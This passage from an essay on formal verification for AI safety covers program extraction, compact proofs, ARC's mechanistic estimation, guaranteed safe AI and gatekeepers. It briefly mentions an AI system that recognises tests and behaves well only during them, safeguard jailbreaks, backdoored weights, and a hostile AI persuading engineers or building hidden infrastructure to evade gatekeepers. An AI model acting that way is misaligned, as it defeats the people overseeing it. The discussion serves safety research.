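2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS converts the network to a simpler equivalent form. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for discrete values in the hidden states. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
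4. It writes *f* and *g* as lookup tables for these discrete values, searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and prints the result as Python.

One network learned to add binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS mapped to two bits, the output digit and the carry. The extracted program outputs 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, and it sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), it outputs 0 and carries 1 for each of the first two digit pairs, then outputs 1, giving 100, which is 4 in binary.

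Michaud and colleagues tried their method, MIPS, on 62 tasks and extracted a fully correct program for 32. They had already excluded tasks that the networks failed to learn, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy to convert to whole numbers. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7.

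GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of the inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the tasks. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, but that model is long outdated, so the comparison is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Current models can also write code and its proof directly from a specification, without extracting anything. Tegmark reported that this worked 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and expected these rates to rise quickly. Extraction is most useful when a network has learned an algorithm that nobody knows how to write.

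### Whether the proof covers the network

Michaud and colleagues translated the extracted adder into Dafny and proved that it correctly adds any two ten-digit binary numbers, ignoring a carry out of the last digit. In his talk, Tegmark described the proof as covering "any numbers whatsoever", but the published theorem covers only ten-digit numbers. The theorem also applies only to the Dafny program. The researchers had tested the network on random samples, and no theorem connects it to the program.

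This doesn't matter if people run the program and discard the network, as Tegmark proposes. The network then has the same role as a language model that suggests proofs to Lean, and its mistakes can't affect the guarantee. If people keep running the network, they also need to prove that

for every *x* in *X*, network(*x*) = program(*x*)

where *X* contains all the inputs that matter.

When *X* is small, a computer can check every input. Interpretability researchers often study networks that add numbers modulo 113, where the result wraps round to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs, so the check is almost instant. Even the ten-digit binary adder has only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pairs. Running the network on all of them would have certified it directly, without extracting a program. But checking all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit decimal numbers would take more than 3,000 years at a billion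 pairs per second.

For a set that large, the extracted program can guide a proof. One could draw a small box around each of the adder's four clusters of hidden states. With four possible pairs of input digits, there are 16 combinations of box and input. For each combination, a verifier could use bound propagation to prove that the network moves every hidden state in the box to the box the program predicts and outputs the right digit. If the network also starts in the right box, induction proves that it correctly adds numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues didn't attempt such a proof.

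The attempt could fail because the network and the program really do differ. Suppose the network adds numbers digit by digit, and a hidden value near 0 means "no carry" while a value near 1 means "carry". If an error of 0.01 in that value grows by 10% with each digit, it passes 0.5 after 42 digits, and the network may start to carry incorrectly. The network would still pass every test on ten-digit numbers, and the program extracted from it could add numbers of any length correctly.

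A program that matches only a few outputs is even weaker evidence of the algorithm behind them. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used a language model to find programs that reproduced wrong answers to visual puzzles. They found programs for about half of the wrong answers from people and from AI models. For each human answer they could reproduce, they typically found two different programs.

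### Extracting programs from transformers

Transformers are harder to translate into programs than small recurrent networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated transformers in two stages into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as collecting information from earlier tokens. They proved that a transformer similar to GPT-2 has an exactly equivalent program in a version of RASP, provided that a linear operation can replace each of its normalisation steps without changing the output.

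The exact program is usually far too long to read, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a text, the program from a one-layer network had 56 lines and the program from a four-layer network had 16,201,616. The second stage therefore deletes everything that has little effect on the output. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most frequent.

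Huang and colleagues accept a shortened program if it gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of random test inputs. People can read and reason about only this shortened program, but the proof of equality with the network covers only the long one.

They trained networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. For eight algorithmic tasks, some networks handled the longer inputs, and the method extracted programs from them. It failed on the three tasks where no network handled the longer inputs. For formal languages, it succeeded on 9 of the 14 where the networks handled longer inputs and on none of the 3 where they didn't. This suggests that networks that generalise well often follow a simple program. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program but may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

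Another approach is to design the network so that extraction is easy. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, in which a temperature setting controls how selectively each part of the network reads values. During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, and each part goes from blending many values to reading only one or two. Software then finds a formula for what each part does. For the task of telling whether two bits differ, the formulas simplify to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

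On 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, the extracted programs reached full accuracy on 20, compared with 21 in the published MIPS results. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. But its program for binary addition was right only 99% of the time, so it can't be proved correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design gives up some of a transformer's flexibility, and they tested it only on small networks.

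### Evidence on Tegmark's conjecture

If Tegmark is right, stronger models should be able to turn more of what networks know into code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. GPT-6 Astra had written the weights of a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated this network into Python. They could analyse the weights with software but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

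That network was unusually easy to translate, because Astra had planned a set of rules and encoded them in the weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many of its neurons acted as on/off switches. Training normally produces a network that uses nearly all its weights.

Astra did worse with networks that the researchers had trained on three new games. It worked out where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it didn't identify the action that hits a mole. It had to read these networks' weights without any tools, so the comparison with the Breakout network isn't exact.

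In another test, Astra had to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, in a single reply and without seeing the images. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. A simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit scored 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size scored 96.7%. Astra could turn some of its knowledge of what digits look like into explicit rules, but the rules were poor.

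Models from late 2025 could barely read weights, so these abilities are improving quickly. This progress fits the conjecture, but it doesn't show that most of a network's knowledge will become extractable. Extracting an algorithm also doesn't supply a specification of what it should do. Nobody can define exactly what counts as a handwritten 7 or a picture of a dog, so even if a model exported a perfect digit reader as code, people would have no general specification to prove it against.

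### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about the network itself, without replacing the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

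All the networks worked in much the same way. Each number received about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number usually received most of the attention, and the network copied it to the output. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy:

*b* ≤ average accuracy over all sequences

Each proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the weights and a general theorem that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. If the explanation behind the program is wrong, *b* may be uselessly low, but it is still a valid lower bound. The length of the proof is roughly the number of calculations the program performs. These are written proofs combined with ordinary numerical computation, and no proof assistant checked them.

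Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for calculating *b*. The longest runs the network on every sequence. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right when the less important numbers are all 10 and when they are all 20, it is also right when they are a mixture of 10s and 20s, so the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter strategies use the explanation of how attention works, and use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

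| Strategy | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simple approximations | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
| Same approximations, with a cruder limit on their errors | 2²² (4 million) | 0.0003% |

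Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. The last row shows how much depends on the small parts of the network that nobody can explain, which Gross and colleagues call noise.

The noise had little effect on the networks' actual accuracy, but a proof has to allow for the worst way it could add up. If 100 unexplained contributions are each +0.01 or −0.01 with random signs, their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but in the worst case it is 1. In a network, this effect can multiply from one operation to the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and then combined the worst cases, the error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that the cancellation of such errors often has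 no short explanation.

A follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), applied the method to networks that combine two symmetries, such as rotations of a solid shape. It found that a new explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations. One set of symmetries has 60 members, so a computer could easily check all 3,600 input pairs. The proofs were useful mainly for comparing explanations, a use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends.

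### The cost for large models

It is hard to see how compact proofs could work for a large language model. The computation needed to run every sequence grows exponentially with the length of the input. The second strategy in the table takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *v*³*k*², where *v* is the vocabulary size and *k* is the input length. If both were 100,000, that would be about 10²⁵ steps. The faster strategies include a term proportional to *v*²*k*², or 10²⁰ steps, which a large organisation could run. But they proved accuracies of 70% or less even for a single-layer network with a very simple task.

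These figures are also optimistic, because the shortcuts depend on features of the small network. A language model has many layers, and unexplained errors can grow at each one. Some specialists in formal methods have concluded that proving theorems about large networks is infeasible because the proofs would take too many resources, and they prefer to verify the ordinary software around the network. This is a judgement about known methods, and a much better understanding of large networks could still make the proofs shorter.

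### Estimating behaviour without a proof

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning about what typically happens might get round the noise problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this approach, which it calls mechanistic estimation. It aims to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will do something, such as fail catastrophically, without having to observe it in tests.

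*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's post on ARC's website, describes ARC's main rule as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose you want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and 60 of the 100 numbers you check do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimate could start from the assumption that each number has a 50% chance and that the numbers are independent. Under that assumption, the 100 results give no information about the other billion or so numbers, and the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. The same rule means that good test results alone can't justify trusting a model's untested behaviour.

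The estimate relies on assumptions that nobody has to prove, so it can be badly wrong. If it is, ARC expects some hidden structure to explain the error, and hopes to find that structure and correct the estimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's main results so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculated the average output of simple layered networks with random weights over random inputs. For example, if the input *x* to a single ReLU follows a standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(*x*) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random draws would typically be off by about 0.06.

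For a whole network, the algorithm approximates the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before. It tracks the values' averages, how they vary together and, for greater accuracy, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. Bound propagation tracks only which values are possible, not how likely they are.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error *ε*, the method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*², where *n* is the number of neurons in each layer, compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

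The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, such as an output exceeding a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Random sampling would usually miss such an event. ARC therefore thinks the approach could help with catastrophic failures, which may be too rare to appear in tests.

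These estimates aren't certificates, because the theorem limits the average error over networks with random weights, and the estimate for any particular network could be wrong. Training also makes the weights far from random. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights changed.

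ARC plans to record structure as training adds it to a network's weights, and to use this record to improve its estimates. ARC acknowledges in the post that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. One reason to track training is that the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If someone hid an algorithm in a network's weights this way, neither ARC's estimates nor a program extractor could reliably find it from the weights alone.

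## Whether safe behaviour in the world can be specified and proved

Proofs about answers, arguments and networks concern what a computer produces. Proving that an AI system won't cause harm requires a mathematical description of the world as well as of the system, because harm depends on what happens after the system's output reaches the world.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general plan for such proofs. Their co-authors include Szegedy, Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

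- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the world model, by a proof or by a limit on the probability of failure.

In the vancomycin proof, for example, the simplified model of the body is the world model, the limit on concentration is the specification, and Marabou and Rocq together are the verifier.

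Dalrymple and colleagues hope to go much further. One specification they discuss is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly harm a person. Stating this formally would require defining harm and causation. They acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each setting.

They want proofs because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without an accident, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A deceptive AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

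What a guarantee needs can be written as a chain:

*R* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *G*

Here *R* is everything that could really happen when the system runs, *M* is everything the world model allows, *S* is everything the specification permits, and *G* is everything people would accept as safe. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If *R* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *S* ⊆ *G*, whatever happens will be safe. The verifier proves only that *M* ⊆ *S*. Whether *R* ⊆ *M* is a scientific question about the world, and whether *S* ⊆ *G* depends on what people value and how well the specification expresses it.

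Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, describes similar gaps in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the property people want, the specification of what the system does, the implementation, and the reality it runs in. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer that people list the threats that worry them and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

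Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps when outsiders have to review a system. But building a good world model requires the list of threats that Hatfield-Dodds asks for, so the formal work has to add enough beyond that list to justify the effort.

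### Dickson's five limitations

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique listing five limitations of formal verification for AI safety. Steve Omohundro, who had written a paper with Tegmark on provably safe systems, answered many of his points.

The first limitation Dickson describes is that proofs are about symbols, so any guarantee about physical behaviour will at best cover a rough approximation of it over a short period. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing system, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. By one estimate he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

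Omohundro replied that engineers already build bridges that last for generations by following precise rules, and that an AI system could prove its designs follow them. Another participant objected that these rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every written rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants stricter models and proofs.

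Ammann replied that a world model can be sound without being exact. Suppose a drone has to stay at least 10 metres from people, and the model allows gusts that push it up to 5 metres off course. A drone that aims to stay 15 metres away meets the specification, whichever of those gusts occur. The model doesn't have to predict which gust will occur, but it must include every gust that could. If a gust pushes the drone 8 metres off course, the proof is still valid, but the drone may come as close as 7 metres to someone.

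Allowing for stronger gusts makes *R* ⊆ *M* more likely to hold but *M* ⊆ *S* harder to prove. If the model allows gusts of any strength, only a drone that stays on the ground can be proved safe. Useful models of this kind are feasible for narrow systems, since the vancomycin proof uses one, so the commenter on Ammann's post who called claims of their feasibility "risible" overstated the case for such systems. But the difficulty grows quickly as a system's surroundings become more varied.

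Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a cautious backup controller when they differ. The guarantee holds only if the world model is sound, and a monitor can detect some cases where it isn't, which answers the commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. Monitors also make short-term guarantees more useful. A verifier could repeatedly check that, a few seconds from now, the backup will still be able to land the drone safely. This works only when recovery is possible, and no backup controller can take back instructions for making a weapon once an AI system has published them.

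The second limitation is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that DNA synthesis machines could come with a proof that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson points out that predicting how a new virus would affect people might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds says the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

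Omohundro replied that he wasn't proposing to predict harm from a DNA sequence. A biosafety board would approve sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes only approved ones. This is much more practical, because the proof only has to cover software and hardware, while biologists judge what is harmful. But the proof wouldn't show that the approved sequences are safe. If the board approves a dangerous one by mistake, the machine can make it without breaking the specification.

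Conversation has no obvious equivalent of an approved list. Dickson notes that a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

Dickson also accused advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now at the agency that funds much of this work, replied that the proposal only requires a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that the limit would have to be extremely low to be interesting. If each request for a dangerous DNA sequence had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

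The third limitation is a lack of data about the starting state of the world. Even a perfect simulation of a body would need to begin with detailed measurements of that body, and mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replied that a guarantee may need only a limit on some quantity, not its exact value. Omohundro gave the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation

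*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

where *m* is the mass, *x* is the distance from the resting point and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. The total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is the speed, never changes. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, *x* can never be further from zero than √(2*E*/*k*). If *k* is 2 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight stays within 1 metre of its resting point forever. The proof doesn't need to know where the weight started or how fast it was moving.

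This answers Dickson for systems with such a conserved quantity. Another participant doubted that brains or large neural networks have anything comparable. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is probably hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still constrain these systems and prove that they stay within the constraints.

The fourth limitation is that AI will not help enough until it is superhuman, which may be too late. Dickson expected AI to help write proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models and specifications. Omohundro expected rapid progress in theorem proving to make verified systems cheap. He has been right about the proofs, as the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but that theorem has a one-line specification that people wrote and can read. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects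 trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI writes more of the proofs, and wants tools that help people examine them.

The fifth limitation is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof applies to the machine they are using. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and the user of an online chatbot can't see which system is answering. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and deletes its own cryptographic keys, so that an altered machine can no longer prove its identity. Someone would still have to check that the factory built the hardware correctly, and Ammann's plan lists this as an open problem.

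### Gödel, Rice and what logic allows

Omohundro argues that formal methods are not optional, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of any safety property that a system really has. The theorem is about first-order logic, a standard formal language for stating axioms:

If *φ* is true in every model of *T*, then *φ* has a proof from *T*.

Here *T* is a set of axioms, *φ* is a statement, and a "model" is any mathematical structure that fits the axioms, not a world model. Omohundro's claim is about what is true of one actual system, while the theorem is about what is true in every such structure.

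Suppose the axioms include that a valve keeps the pressure in a water tank below 5 bar, but nothing about the strength of the tank's walls. The real tank never bursts because its walls can withstand 20 bar. But "the tank never bursts" can't be proved from these axioms, because they are also true of a tank whose walls fail at 3 bar. An engineer could prove it by adding the strength of the walls as an axiom, but the same proof would be valid even if the real walls had corroded and the new axiom was false.

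The claim can fail for software too. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and sounds an alarm if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the alarm never sounds. But by another of Gödel's theorems, the second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the alarm stays silent. The two theorems don't conflict, because the axioms also fit strange structures in which the search finds a "contradiction" after a number of steps larger than any ordinary whole number.

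Few people would want to build this program, and stronger axioms could prove that it stays silent. Omohundro's practical argument is that engineers should design systems whose safety is easy enough to prove, and reject any system that comes without a proof. That argument doesn't depend on Gödel.

Rice's theorem (1953) can seem to rule out this approach, because it implies that no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever output "open the valve". For any program *P* that doesn't output this itself, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then outputs "open the valve". The new program gives that output exactly when *P* stops, so the procedure could decide whether *P* stops. Alan Turing showed that no procedure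 can do this for every such program.

However, this still allows proofs about particular programs, since it rules out only a single procedure that works for all of them. It is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to output "keep the valve closed" never outputs "open the valve", and the theorems about lean-zip cover a far more complicated program. A system that runs only programs with accepted proofs doesn't need to decide every case, though it will reject some safe programs.

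### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a theorem that sounds more worrying. They show that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

- The system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- The system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- The system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

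Their proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing. In the simplest version, a system *A* always gives an answer, and always gives the same answer to the same question. People ask it whether programs stop, then write a program *G* that sends *A* the question of whether *G* itself stops. If *A* answers "yes", *G* runs forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops immediately.

1. If *A* answered "yes", *G* would run forever and the answer would be false. So if *A* is safe, it doesn't answer "yes".
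2. *A* must therefore give some other answer, which makes *G* stop.
3. Anyone who trusts *A* to be safe can follow this argument and so has a proof that *G* stops.
4. *A* can't give the correct answer, so it isn't an AGI by this definition.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of AGI. A system could solve every other problem that people can solve and still fail the definition because of *G*. People have the same weakness. A program could ask Alice whether it will stop, then run forever if she says "yes". She could never correctly say "yes", although her friends might be able to prove that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't trying to show that human reasoning is superior. They also note that developers could build a new system that answers correctly about *G*, but another program could defeat that system in the same way.

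Trust matters because the proof in step 3 assumes that *A* is safe. Without that assumption, people may not have a proof that *G* stops either. The definition of "safe" matters even more for the question of harm, because a system that only says true things counts as safe even if it gives terrorists accurate instructions for making a nerve agent.

Weakening the definitions doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the question is whether a program stops within *T* steps, some programs have a short proof that they don't, but *A* needs almost *T* steps to find out. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and give probabilities that must be within 0.25 of the truth. For each such system, some program provably stops at least 99% of the time, but the system always declines to answer about that program.

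They suggest programs that consult an AI system about themselves may become plausible as AI grows more general. For example, a trading program might ask a model to predict the program's next trade, then do the opposite. To never be wrong, the model would have to decline to answer such questions, which is a minor limitation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful system that makes no false claims, and it has no bearing on whether people can specify harm.

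### Bounding the rate of failure

Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as companies may not sell a drug without figures for its side effects. He prefers provable bounds, but his comparison supports measurement at least as much as proof, because drug companies get their figures from trials.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for AI systems. A public authority first chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, *δ*, and the range of conditions the certificate will cover, *ε*. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer then has to show that the system's failure rate is at most *δ*.

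They illustrate the method with a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian:

1. The developer draws random images of pedestrians that the network recognises correctly.
2. Software adds random glare, scratches or noise to each image many times, and records the network's highest score for a wrong label each time.
3. If these scores fit a bell curve, the software uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong label would win.
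4. The software averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is at most *δ*.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent images, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). To be 99% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, a developer needs at least 23,000 images, even if the measured rate is zero. Levy and Perl suggest aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. For a target of one failure in a billion images, this formula would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

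The bell curve is also least reliable at the very low probabilities that matter most. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the centre, where a developer will have almost no data to check the fit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails if the scores don't follow a bell curve, which often happens when the method tests how language models respond to typing errors. The estimates can still be close. In one comparison, the method estimated that a system would withstand 94.44% of such errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. But that difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a target of one in a billion.

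The procedure also starts with images the network gets right, so a pedestrian it misses in perfect conditions wouldn't count against the certificate. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real one to future work.

A proof about every input in a set offers a different kind of assurance:

| | Statistical certificate | Proof over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
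| Conclusion | Failures are probably no more common than *δ* | No failure exists in the set |
| Inputs | Random draws from a stated distribution | Every member of a stated set |
| Deliberate attacks | An attacker can search for the rare failures | An attacker has to go outside the set |
| Access to the network | Outputs are enough | The verifier needs the weights |
| Size of network | Any network that people can run often enough | Networks whose structure allows tight bounds |

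α,β-CROWN has verified properties of networks with far more than a few thousand neurons, so Levy and Perl's argument that formal verification can't handle networks above that size is out of date. Proofs about the largest language models are still out of reach, though. A statistical certificate is more practical for such models when failures are accidental and the target is modest. It is much weaker against people who look for failures on purpose, and Levy and Perl don't claim that it covers that case.

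Neither method determines which conditions should be covered. If the authority leaves fog out of *ε*, or a verifier's set of inputs contains no foggy images, the car may pass and still fail to brake in fog.

### Verified software around the model

Both sides agree that people can verify much of the ordinary software around an AI model. Dickson thinks this will be valuable as AI begins to run power plants and water systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. Omohundro says his main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, not to prove that an AI system's own behaviour is safe.

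There is good evidence that this can work. In a programme run by the US agency DARPA, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann's plan, the main obstacle has been that the effort of writing proofs grows too quickly as software gets larger, and AI could remove much of that effort.

The recent history of guaranteed safe AI reflects this agreement. Ammann now directs a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each proposed action before allowing it. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was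 less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient.

ARIA also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control rely on.

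According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on AI in physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed attempt at physical guarantees, and still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But it has postponed much of the work that would have tested the more ambitious parts of the proposal.

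A firewall is a good target for formal verification because its specification can be fairly simple, for example that only messages signed with an approved key get through. Proving that the firewall meets this specification wouldn't stop an AI system from persuading an engineer to hand over the key.

The two sides still disagree about how much verified software can do for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI models themselves safe. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at many tasks, so people will go on using networks that nobody can verify. He also doubts that restricting AI to answering questions would help, because a user can write a simple loop that asks for the best next action and sends the answer to a robot.

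Omohundro would put the gatekeeper between the AI and the robot. The AI could propose any action, but the robot would carry out only those with an accepted proof of safety. This requires a formal specification of safe actions for each machine and works only on machines that have a gatekeeper. When another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.
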